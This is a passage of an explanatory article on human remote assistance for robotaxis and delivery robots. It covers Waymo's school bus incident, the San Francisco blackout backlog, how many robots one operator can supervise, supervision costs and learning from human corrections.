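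Tesla gives its operators more control. They can give advice, change the car's path and order a short nudge forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive the car directly, which Tesla describes as rare in its letter. Before they take control, the car must be stationary and working properly, and the connection must pass a check. The software then limits the speed to 10 mph. This is remote driving under SAE International's definitions, but a short delay matters little at such a low speed.

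Tesla says it allows direct control so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why a company might want this. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that around 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away.

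Direct control, however, brings back the problems of delay and narrow camera views. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla filed a crash report that regulators class as a remote operator collision. One collision isn't enough to show which design is safer, particularly since nobody knows how often Tesla's operators take control. Risking a slow scrape against a fence may be justified to clear an ambulance's path, but not to save a passenger three minutes.

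Remote assistants also do work that the software can't. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The car had already braked on its own. The child had minor injuries.

### What the companies would not disclose

The central finding of *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, is that all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests means little because the car resolves most of them itself.

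That argument is sound for raw requests, but it doesn't apply to the number of requests an agent answers or the share of answers that change what the car does. Markey had asked for that share too. Motional did reveal that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that the software has improved at getting round obstacles relative to other problems, but not whether the cars call for help less often overall.

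Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a car that rarely asks for help may be either very capable or overconfident. It would be more useful to know how often assistants give a wrong answer and how often the vehicle rejects it. Markey also asked about every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Waymo withheld its records as confidential, five weeks after one of its agents had given a wrong answer in Austin.

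The companies were more open about one-way latency. The table gives the figures that they supplied in their letters or to Markey's office afterwards.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
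| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats the higher figures as a danger and cites Neumeier's 300-millisecond limit, which applies to the round trip in remote driving. A round trip of about 500 milliseconds would be too long for an agent abroad to steer a Waymo car. But an agent answering a question takes several seconds to read it, consider it and send a reply, so an extra fifth of a second makes little difference. The total time between the question and the answer matters more, because a light can change or a child can step off the curb before the answer arrives.

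About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Waymo argues that network routes matter more than distance, but Markey's office replies that Waymo's own latencies suggest otherwise. The Philippines is about 11,000 km from California, and light would take about 55 milliseconds to travel that far through a straight glass fibre. Distance alone could explain about half of the extra 100 milliseconds of latency.

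A better objection is that agents in the Philippines may not know American road rules, such as those for school buses, which can differ between countries. The agents need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, and Waymo is the only company with a substantial number of agents who lack a US licence. Waymo replies in its letter that the agents learn local road rules and retrain every six months, and that a US team handles the most complex cases, such as collisions.

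Markey's office also notes that several companies' cars pull over when they lose contact with their assistants, and takes this as a sign that the cars depend on them. Motional describes the same behaviour as caution. Both can be right, because a car may drive for an hour without help and then meet something it can't resolve. It then depends on its assistants to finish the trip, even if it never needs them to avoid a collision. However, this holds only if the assistants' answers never affect safety.

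### The school bus in Austin

In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. On an undivided road, this includes oncoming drivers. NTSB investigators reconstructed one such stop by a school bus in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that does not yet name a cause.

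At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop-sign arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the question was pending, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo car.

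An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the original fault. Waymo's software has a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while its signals were still active.

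Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault. In November 2025 it installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer put avoiding an obstruction ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. The car in the January case should have had this rule, but the rule applies only when the bus's signals are active, and the agent had just told the car that they weren't.

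The agent may have given the wrong answer because they misread the picture or the question, or pressed the wrong key. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture, but a missing licence and a delay are both unlikely explanations. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical one-way latency is 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were also still out when the car drove past, so a picture from any moment during the exchange should have shown them.

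### Why the car accepted the answer

All the companies say the vehicle will reject dangerous advice. Their examples involve advice about movement. A remote agent proposes a path, and the car compares it with what its sensors detect and waits if a cyclist is in the way. The car is good at this check because it measures the positions of nearby objects many times a second.

The answer in Austin was a statement of fact rather than a proposed path that the car could check for obstacles. The car had to decide what kind of situation it was in, and "No" changed that decision. Once the car treated the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle, driving past in an empty lane was a normal manoeuvre that would pass any collision check. This is an inference from the published sequence of events, since neither Waymo nor the NTSB has explained how the software used the answer.

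A test for collisions also misses the danger the law is meant to prevent. Children may run out from behind a bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can detect them in time. Waymo noted in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the risk, but a car at 35 mph travels about 16 metres in a second, which leaves little room to avoid a child who appears at the bus's front bumper.

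A robot asks about things it is unsure of, so it will generally struggle to recognise a wrong answer. If it had strong evidence that the signals were active, it wouldn't have needed to ask. The check works best on advice that depends on things the robot knows well, such as distances, and worst on the judgements it leaves to people.

The standards described earlier exclude safety-critical tasks from remote assistance. Yet the agent's answer seems to have affected safety as much as pressing the accelerator would have, even though on paper the agent only supplied information and the car did all the driving. The car had stopped correctly and set off after the agent answered wrongly. Koopman's suggestion that calls for help needn't be a safety problem holds only when a wrong answer would do no harm.

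Wrong advice explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The recall report attributes the autumn incidents to software alone, and only the NTSB's account of 12 January describes a wrong answer from an agent. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

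Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also looking into a case from 25 March. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March.

Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers depend on how often each encounters a school bus. In January, Waymo's safety chief said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, according to Education Week (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's record at school buses was ten times worse than that of human drivers. The human record isn't good either. Five people also drove past the bus on East Oltorf Street, though unlike the Waymo, none of them had stopped and asked for help first.

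### Making a wrong answer less dangerous

Suppose a car has stopped for a bus and is undecided, so it gives a 50% chance that the signals are active. Suppose also that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 2%.

Whether 2% is low enough depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for an inactive one, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 0.1%. A single "No" from a fairly reliable agent leaves that chance at 2%, about 20 times too high.

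One remedy is to ask a second agent. If that agent also answers "No" and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 0.04%, and the car can go. Goldberg and Chen showed in 2001 that a robot that combines instructions from many sources can perform well even when a sizeable share of them are faulty. But two agents who see the same picture and question will often make the same mistake. If half of the errors come from a misleading picture that would fool anybody, a second "No" lowers the chance only to about 1%, which is still ten times too high.

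The second agent should therefore get different evidence, such as a close-up of the side of the bus or a few seconds of video instead of a still. A single frame, for example, may show flashing lights while they are off. The car could also provide the second opinion by checking, after it gets the answer, whether anything that resembles a stop arm is still out.

Under an asymmetric rule, the car would accept "Yes, the signals are active" immediately from anybody, because the worst result is an unnecessary wait. It would treat "No" as one piece of evidence, and stay where it is until its own estimate of the probability that the signals are active had fallen far enough or the bus had folded in its arms and moved off. Perseverance's path check has a similar bias towards caution.

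This rule would probably have prevented the violation in Austin, as long as the car still had some evidence of active signals. The delay would usually be short, because children usually board within a minute or two. But a car could wait a long time beside a parked bus with a broken stop arm, so the rule needs a way to escalate, for instance to Waymo's more senior US team.

However, stopping isn't always safer. The Waymo car in front of the ambulance was stationary, and its caution was the problem. A workable rule would have to specify which mistake is worse in each type of situation. Moving when the car should stop is worse at a school bus, pedestrian crossing or railway crossing, but staying put may be worse when an ambulance is trying to get past or the car is stuck on the tracks. Somebody has to write that list in advance, and it will have gaps for the same reason that the robot's list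 of questions does.

The easiest way to reduce wrong answers is to ask better questions. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent can't see any signals in the picture. It also leaves out what the car will do next. A better version is "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arm out? If you answer no, the car will drive past", which gives the agent something specific to look for and a reason to look twice. The choices should include "can't tell", and the car should stay put if the agent picks it. KnowNo's "none of these" option serves a similar purpose for language models.

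Working conditions also affect the answers. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification after a mistake until they have retrained. Measuring handling time makes sense for a question about a dirty seat, but it gives agents a reason to rush a question about a school bus. Agents may also come to expect the answer "No" if most of the buses they see are parked or have their signals off, much as the operator in Tempe came to expect an uneventful drive.

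Of these remedies, the asymmetric rule looks the strongest for school buses, because it still works when the agent, the picture and the question are all at fault. Better wording should reduce wrong answers but can't eliminate them. A second opinion helps most where waiting causes serious problems and the car can't simply wait until the situation is clear.

A company can also make it unnecessary for the robot to ask. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were on the road, and Waymo refused. Koopman adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the stops. These measures would have cost Waymo some business for a few hours a day, but they don't require a better detector or a more careful agent, and a company can adopt them within days, while it checks whether its fix has worked.

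## How many robots can one person supervise?

A company whose robots sometimes need human help must decide how many people to have on duty. With too few, robots have to wait, sometimes where stopping is dangerous, while with too many, supervision may cost as much as having people do the job. A simple formula estimates how many robots one person can handle, but it assumes a steady flow of work, and fleets have problems when many robots need help at once.

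### Neglect time and interaction time

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the formula in 2003. It uses two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long an operator needs to get it working properly again.

While one robot works alone, the operator has a period of NT to spend on others. Each of them takes up IT, so the operator can serve NT/IT other robots before the first one needs attention again. Counting the first robot as well gives the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working properly:

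fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a delivery robot drives for 570 seconds between problems, and an operator needs 30 seconds to solve each one. The fan-out is 570/30 + 1, or 20 robots.

This works only if the robots need help strictly in turn and the operator never pauses. In practice, two robots get stuck at once and one has to wait. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people control drones, and several colleagues therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

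fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to understand the scene, or hasn't noticed the problem. If the delivery robot waits 15 seconds for the operator to become free and another 15 while the operator works out what has happened, the fan-out falls to 570/60 + 1, or about 10.

The new formula is cautious, because a robot waiting in a queue doesn't take up the operator's time. With ten robots, this operator would be busy about 71% of the time. The remaining time is left for when several robots need help at once.

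In a drone simulation published in 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that accounting for waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%. The largest cause was that operators lost situation awareness, which left drones waiting for attention. A robot that signals when it needs help should reduce this kind of waiting, as long as it can detect its own problems.

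Neglect time also depends on where the robot is. A delivery robot can wait on a wide pavement for five minutes without getting in anyone's way, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can't. One operator can therefore supervise fewer cars than delivery robots, even if both need help equally often and their problems are equally easy to solve.

### What fleets report

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each week the fleet drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour covered about 340 miles and 34 rides.

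These ratios don't show how often the cars need help, and Senator Markey's office found that the companies keep that figure secret. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. With 43 vehicles per agent, an agent who spends half the time answering handles 60 requests an hour, or one for every 6 miles of driving. An agent who spends only 5% of the time answering handles six an hour, or one for every 57 miles. The ratio therefore sets only an upper limit on how often the cars need help, which is about one request every 3 miles if agents answer without pause.

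By August 2026 Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars and provided about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If it still had 70 agents, each would have about 57 cars, but Waymo may well have hired more. At a hearing in San Francisco in March, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The refusal is odd because Waymo had published both numbers two weeks earlier.

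Chinese figures vary more. Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, reported in 2025 that one remote assistant supported about 20 cars, and aimed for 30 by the end of that year. China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in 2023 that call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The ratios probably differ partly because the jobs do. Someone who must watch particular cars can handle far fewer than someone who responds to whichever car needs help.

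The ratio also depends on whether a company counts only the people on duty or everyone it employs. At the truck company Aurora, remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, according to Interiano. They average 42 hours a week, so staffing one position around the clock takes four people. If Waymo used the same schedule, its 70 agents on duty would require about 280 on the payroll, which is about 11 vehicles per agent employed, compared with 43 per agent on duty.

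### The delivery robots of Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin, has operated delivery robots in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. The fleet has grown from four robots to more than 20, and the robots drive more than 7,000 km a month by themselves, up from 56 km at launch.

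The headline is wrong about the 99.2%, which is a share of the distance, not of the journeys. On a 1.5 km trip, the remaining 0.8% is 12 metres, about the width of a road. The figure would therefore be the same whether a person steered the robot across one road on every trip or drove it for the whole of one trip in 125 and gave no help on the others. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) claims that remote staff steer the robots through every crosswalk, but offers no evidence of this from Seoul.

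A better measure is the number of interventions per delivery, which has fallen to about an eighth of its level at launch. If each intervention takes as long as before, neglect time has risen roughly eightfold. An operator who could handle two robots at launch had an NT/IT of 1. That ratio would now be 8, for a fan-out of 9. An operator who could handle three would now have a fan-out of 17. Fewer interventions therefore explain most but not all of the increase.

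The rest may come from a change in the operators' work. They used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. Robots don't have to wait for somebody to notice them, and the system doesn't rely on people staying alert while nothing happens. The company also credits the new system for faster deliveries. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%.

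The operators seem to do very little steering. The robots work 14 hours a day and together cover 7,000 km a month, or about 17 km an hour. A person is involved in about 130 metres of that hourly distance, which takes roughly two minutes at walking pace. But measuring by distance leaves out the time an operator spends looking around to find out why a robot has stopped. The fleet also has only a little over 20 robots, so the company can't yet have shown that one operator could handle many more on these streets.

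Woowa plans to deliver to apartment doors in Seoul next year (Lim, 2026, *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*). Lifts, locked doors and narrow corridors will probably cause new problems, and each operator may supervise fewer robots for a while.

Better software further increases the number of robots one person can supervise. Rojas reports that Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, cut interventions by a third with a new navigation model. If interventions take as long as before, neglect time (how long a robot can run unattended) rises by half, and an operator with 20 robots could handle about 29.

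### When the requests arrive together

Large fleets need proportionally less spare staff than small ones, as long as robots run into trouble independently. The number of requests for help per minute typically varies by about the square root of its average, so the variation grows more slowly than the fleet. If a small fleet averages four requests a minute, the number varies by about two, or half the average. If a larger fleet averages 100, it varies by about ten, or a tenth of the average.

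This advantage disappears when one event affects many robots. In a hypothetical city with 800 robotaxis, ten agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day five arrive each minute, so the agents are busy only a quarter of the time and the staffing looks generous.

Then the traffic lights fail and 25 requests arrive each minute. The agents can clear only 20 a minute, so the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Even if requests return to normal at once, the agents need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

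Near the limit, small changes in the number of agents or the difficulty of the questions have a large effect on the backlog. Thirteen agents could clear 26 requests a minute, so hardly any backlog would form. But if the questions are harder than usual and take 45 seconds each, ten agents clear only about 13 a minute, and the same half-hour leaves about 350 cars waiting. This calculation overstates the backlog in the later stages, because a car that is already stopped and waiting doesn't send more requests.

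### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car sends a request to a human agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic signals failed as early as noon but that its cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

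The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. So the software could usually handle a dark signal. The failure was in the arrangement for the minority of cases in which it requested confirmation. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

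Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although the SFCTA's account of the March hearing describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but people had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases.

The number of stops is an imperfect measure of the backlog. Waymo points out that it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that it leaves out stops of less than two minutes, which can also cause long queues of traffic. Both criticisms are fair. Determining how bad the backlog was would require knowing how many requests the cars sent and how long they waited for answers, which the alliance says Waymo has not disclosed.

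*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Firefighters arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, and had to move a Waymo car out of the way.

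Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service prevents new trips, but cars already on the street still have to get past the same unlit traffic signals to reach a depot.

### Why did the agents fall behind?

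Rough arithmetic suggests that the number of dark signals alone can't explain the backlog. If half of the 7,000 crossings took place in the hour before Waymo suspended service, and each of those needed an answer, agents would have received about 58 requests a minute. Seventy agents, the number on duty two months later, could keep up if each answer took less than about 72 seconds, and Waymo's agents normally answer within seconds.

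So either the answers took much longer than usual, or far fewer agents were available for San Francisco, or the cars sent many requests about other things, such as the traffic jams around them. The fleet may also have had fewer agents in December than in February. Waymo hasn't published enough information for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

Another possibility, which Smith labels as speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis that evening, and answering the tenth car in a line doesn't help until the first one moves. The taxi alliance's filing includes a photograph of at least ten Waymo cars in a row on a stretch of Broadway leading to a stop sign, not a traffic light.

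Poor connections may have added to the delay, since the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). They were probably not the main cause, because Waymo blames the backlog of requests and nearly all the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and acknowledged after the blackout that they no longer suited its scale. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can now also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. According to the SFCTA, the company has also given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for prioritizing problems.

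In the queue example, halving the requests from 25 to 12.5 a minute would prevent the backlog without adding agents, so the blackout setting is a good remedy for the next blackout. It wouldn't help after an earthquake that left rubble in the streets, because knowing that the power is out isn't enough to determine whether a car can drive over a fallen cable. As Waymo describes it, the alert covers only requests about signals, though the company could extend it to other kinds.

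When cars send fewer requests for confirmation, people also check fewer of their decisions. A car that crosses an intersection with dark traffic signals without confirmation relies entirely on its own software to predict what other drivers will do, and many of those drivers are confused. Waymo's cars handled most dark signals without trouble, so the tradeoff is probably reasonable, but crash records from later blackouts would be better evidence than the company's confidence.

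Taking cars off the road also works if the company does it before they get stuck. In the example, removing a fifth of the fleet would cut requests from 25 to 20 a minute, which the ten agents could just about clear, but the company would lose some fares. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argues that the blackout shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operations.

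### The fireworks of July 2026

Waymo's cars stalled in large numbers again on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes, and the jam trapped the city's shuttle buses.

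The cause seems to have been different. Waymo blames severe congestion, the crowds and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some of the cars drove off when the traffic cleared, while others ran out of battery as they idled and had to wait for a tow truck. Waymo doesn't mention a backlog of requests. There may still have been one, but more remote agents couldn't have recharged the cars that ran out of battery.

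The robotaxis were not the only problem that night. Uber, which competes with Waymo, sent city officials a letter blaming Waymo's cars for blocking key roads. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a long line of stalled Waymos on one connecting road, but also more visitors than expected, many of whom drove their own cars. Waymo has confirmed that some of its cars had flat batteries but has not said how many.

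Still, on both evenings many cars had the same problem in the same place, and the people who could help them were too few or too far away. The helpers were mostly remote agents in December and tow crews in July. The head of the firefighters' union told KQED that Waymo's cars sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first can't handle a situation, the rest block the road behind it. A fleet in which every car runs the same software is especially prone to this, because the next car probably can't handle the situation either.

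### What supervision costs

Waymo hasn't published what its agents cost, so the table below assumes $30 an hour per agent, including overheads. Agents in the Philippines presumably cost less. In February each Waymo vehicle provided about 0.8 rides an hour, averaged over the whole week. The table shows what supervision would cost per ride at that rate if agents were on duty around the clock.

| Vehicles per agent | Cost of agents per ride |
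|---|---|
| 1 | $37.80 |
| 3 | $12.60 |
| 20 | $1.89 |
| 43 | $0.88 |
| 86 | $0.44 |

For comparison, a taxi driver who costs the same and completes two rides an hour costs $15 a ride. One agent for every three vehicles would therefore save little, especially as the robotaxi itself is expensive. Having 20 vehicles per agent achieves most of the saving, and going from 43 to 86 vehicles saves only another 44 cents a ride.

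A robotaxi company would save little by giving each agent more cars to supervise, and it could lose a lot when many cars need help at once. Doubling Waymo's agents from 70 to 140 would add about 88 cents to the cost of each ride. A reserve that worked only during storms, blackouts and big events would cost far less. These figures exclude the people who answer the emergency hotline, help passengers, and tow and charge the cars. There may be more to save on that work.

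Supervision costs matter more for delivery robots, because each delivery brings in less money. If a delivery in Seoul is a 3 km round trip, the fleet's combined 17 km an hour is enough for between five and six deliveries. One operator supervising the whole fleet at $15 an hour would add about $2.70 to the cost of each delivery. With one operator for every two or three robots, as at launch, supervision would cost more than $20 per delivery.

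Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics laboratory, expects robot delivery to become profitable at 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide, according to 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. At 20 robots per operator, a fleet of that size would need 100 to 150 operators on duty. A bigger fleet spreads software development costs over more deliveries, but it lowers the supervision cost per delivery only if each operator handles more robots or each robot makes more deliveries an hour.

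Companies also don't pay for all the supervision their robots need. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising driverless cars. When firefighters move a robotaxi or a dispatcher waits on hold for most of an hour, the city pays for their time, and a patient whose ambulance is delayed may be seriously harmed. A company that weighs only its own costs will therefore keep too few people in reserve. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, which would move some of the cost back to the companies.

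## Do human corrections make later corrections unnecessary?

Supervision would cost much less if robots learned from every correction. When a delivery robot stops at an unfamiliar kerb and a person steers it over, the company can use the recording to train its software to do the same. Many robot makers deploy unfinished robots under human supervision and expect the corrections to gradually reduce the need for supervisors. In experiments, corrections remove common failures within hours, but rare ones take far longer.

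### Why a robot that only copies people drifts

Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up mugs from 100 recordings of people controlling it remotely. In every recording, the gripper moves smoothly to the handle. On its first try alone, the robot strays a centimetre to the left. No recording contains that position, so the next movement is partly a guess and takes the gripper two centimetres off course, where the recordings are even less useful. Skilled operators rarely make such errors, so they rarely demonstrate how to recover from them.

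Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a robot errs with probability *ε* per step in the situations people demonstrated, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²*ε*. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes. If one mistake never led to another, the expected number would be *Tε*, or 0.1.

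Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the robot first learns from demonstrations and then runs by itself while an expert specifies the right action for each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to all the earlier examples, retrains the robot and repeats. The expected cost of mistakes then grows with *uTε*, where *u* is the extra cost of one mistake if the expert takes over straight afterwards. *u* is small when a gripper is a centimetre off course, but large when a mug has smashed on the floor, and the guarantee is then much weaker.

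DAgger is awkward for human experts, who have to supply the right steering without being in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe and that people probably steer worse because the machine seems to respond late. In their human-gated version, the person watches, takes over when necessary and then hands control back. Most of the recent methods use some form of this approach.

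### One round of corrections

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for one round. A two-armed robot, starting with a model trained on demonstrations, had to pick up a screwdriver bit and insert it into a holder.

The robot attempts the task while a person watches. When it gets into trouble, the person takes over with a virtual-reality controller, fixes the problem and hands control back without restarting. The software records every movement and whether the person or the robot made it. It keeps only the runs that succeed.

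During retraining, the program draws on the new recordings five times as often as on the old demonstrations. It also balances human and robot movements within the new recordings so that the robot's movements don't outweigh the few corrections. The robot receives an updated model after every five successful runs, and the researchers again measure the intervention rate, which is the share of the time that a person is in control.

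The robot completed 41 successful runs in 21.6 minutes, and the person steered for about 48 seconds (3.69%) of that time. If the program balanced human and robot movements evenly, those 48 seconds supplied about 42% of the training examples. The whole session took less than an hour on eight high-end processors.

In 20 test runs without help, the robot then completed 80% of the task's stages on average. A version trained only on the human movements in the new recordings averaged 67.5%, so the robot's own successful movements were useful too. Across four tasks, the method worked better than training on a similar amount of extra demonstrations. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in clothes folding, where extra demonstrations helped less and less while corrections continued to help. Updating the model during the session mostly saved time, since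 the final performance was about the same when Gu and colleagues collected all the corrections first and retrained afterwards.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, a system that treats a human takeover as a sign that the person had stopped trusting the robot, and gives less weight to data on what the robot did just before.

### What the intervention rate leaves out

The intervention rate fell during the screwdriver session, but Gu and colleagues caution that the rate doesn't measure how well the robot works alone. Jiang and colleagues also found that novices step in earlier than experienced users, so a change of staff can lower the rate even if the robot stays the same.

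The intervention rate also counts only the time spent steering. Somebody watched the robot for all 21.6 minutes to steer it for 48 seconds. If a person still has to watch every minute, a lower rate saves almost no labour.

Comparisons between systems can also mislead. *ARMADA* (2025) presents a system that detects failures itself and calls for help. Two rounds of retraining cut its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA's rate had further to fall. It needed more human help at the start because it rewinds the robot to an earlier position after a failure.

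Human interventions also don't always improve on the robot's actions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) also treats teleoperated corrections of humanoids, which have more joints to control, as a mixture of good and bad. A robot that copies every correction will therefore learn some mistakes.

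### Practice as well as correction

The best recent systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to success. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an influential early example. It learned precise tasks within hours of practice on a real robot, but trained a small network from scratch for each task.

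*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a large vision-language-action model. People label each run as a success or failure and correct some of them. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. If an action brings the robot closer to success than expected, the program marks it as positive. It also marks every human correction as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. After retraining, the robot generates only the kind of action marked positive.

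Amin and colleagues don't rely on corrections alone because human takeovers disrupt the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections don't teach a robot to work faster. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes, and the robot refines the rest through practice.

With practice and corrections, the robot made more than twice as many espressos per hour and folded more than twice as much mixed laundry. Its failure rate roughly halved on both. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every task except mixed laundry, and once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

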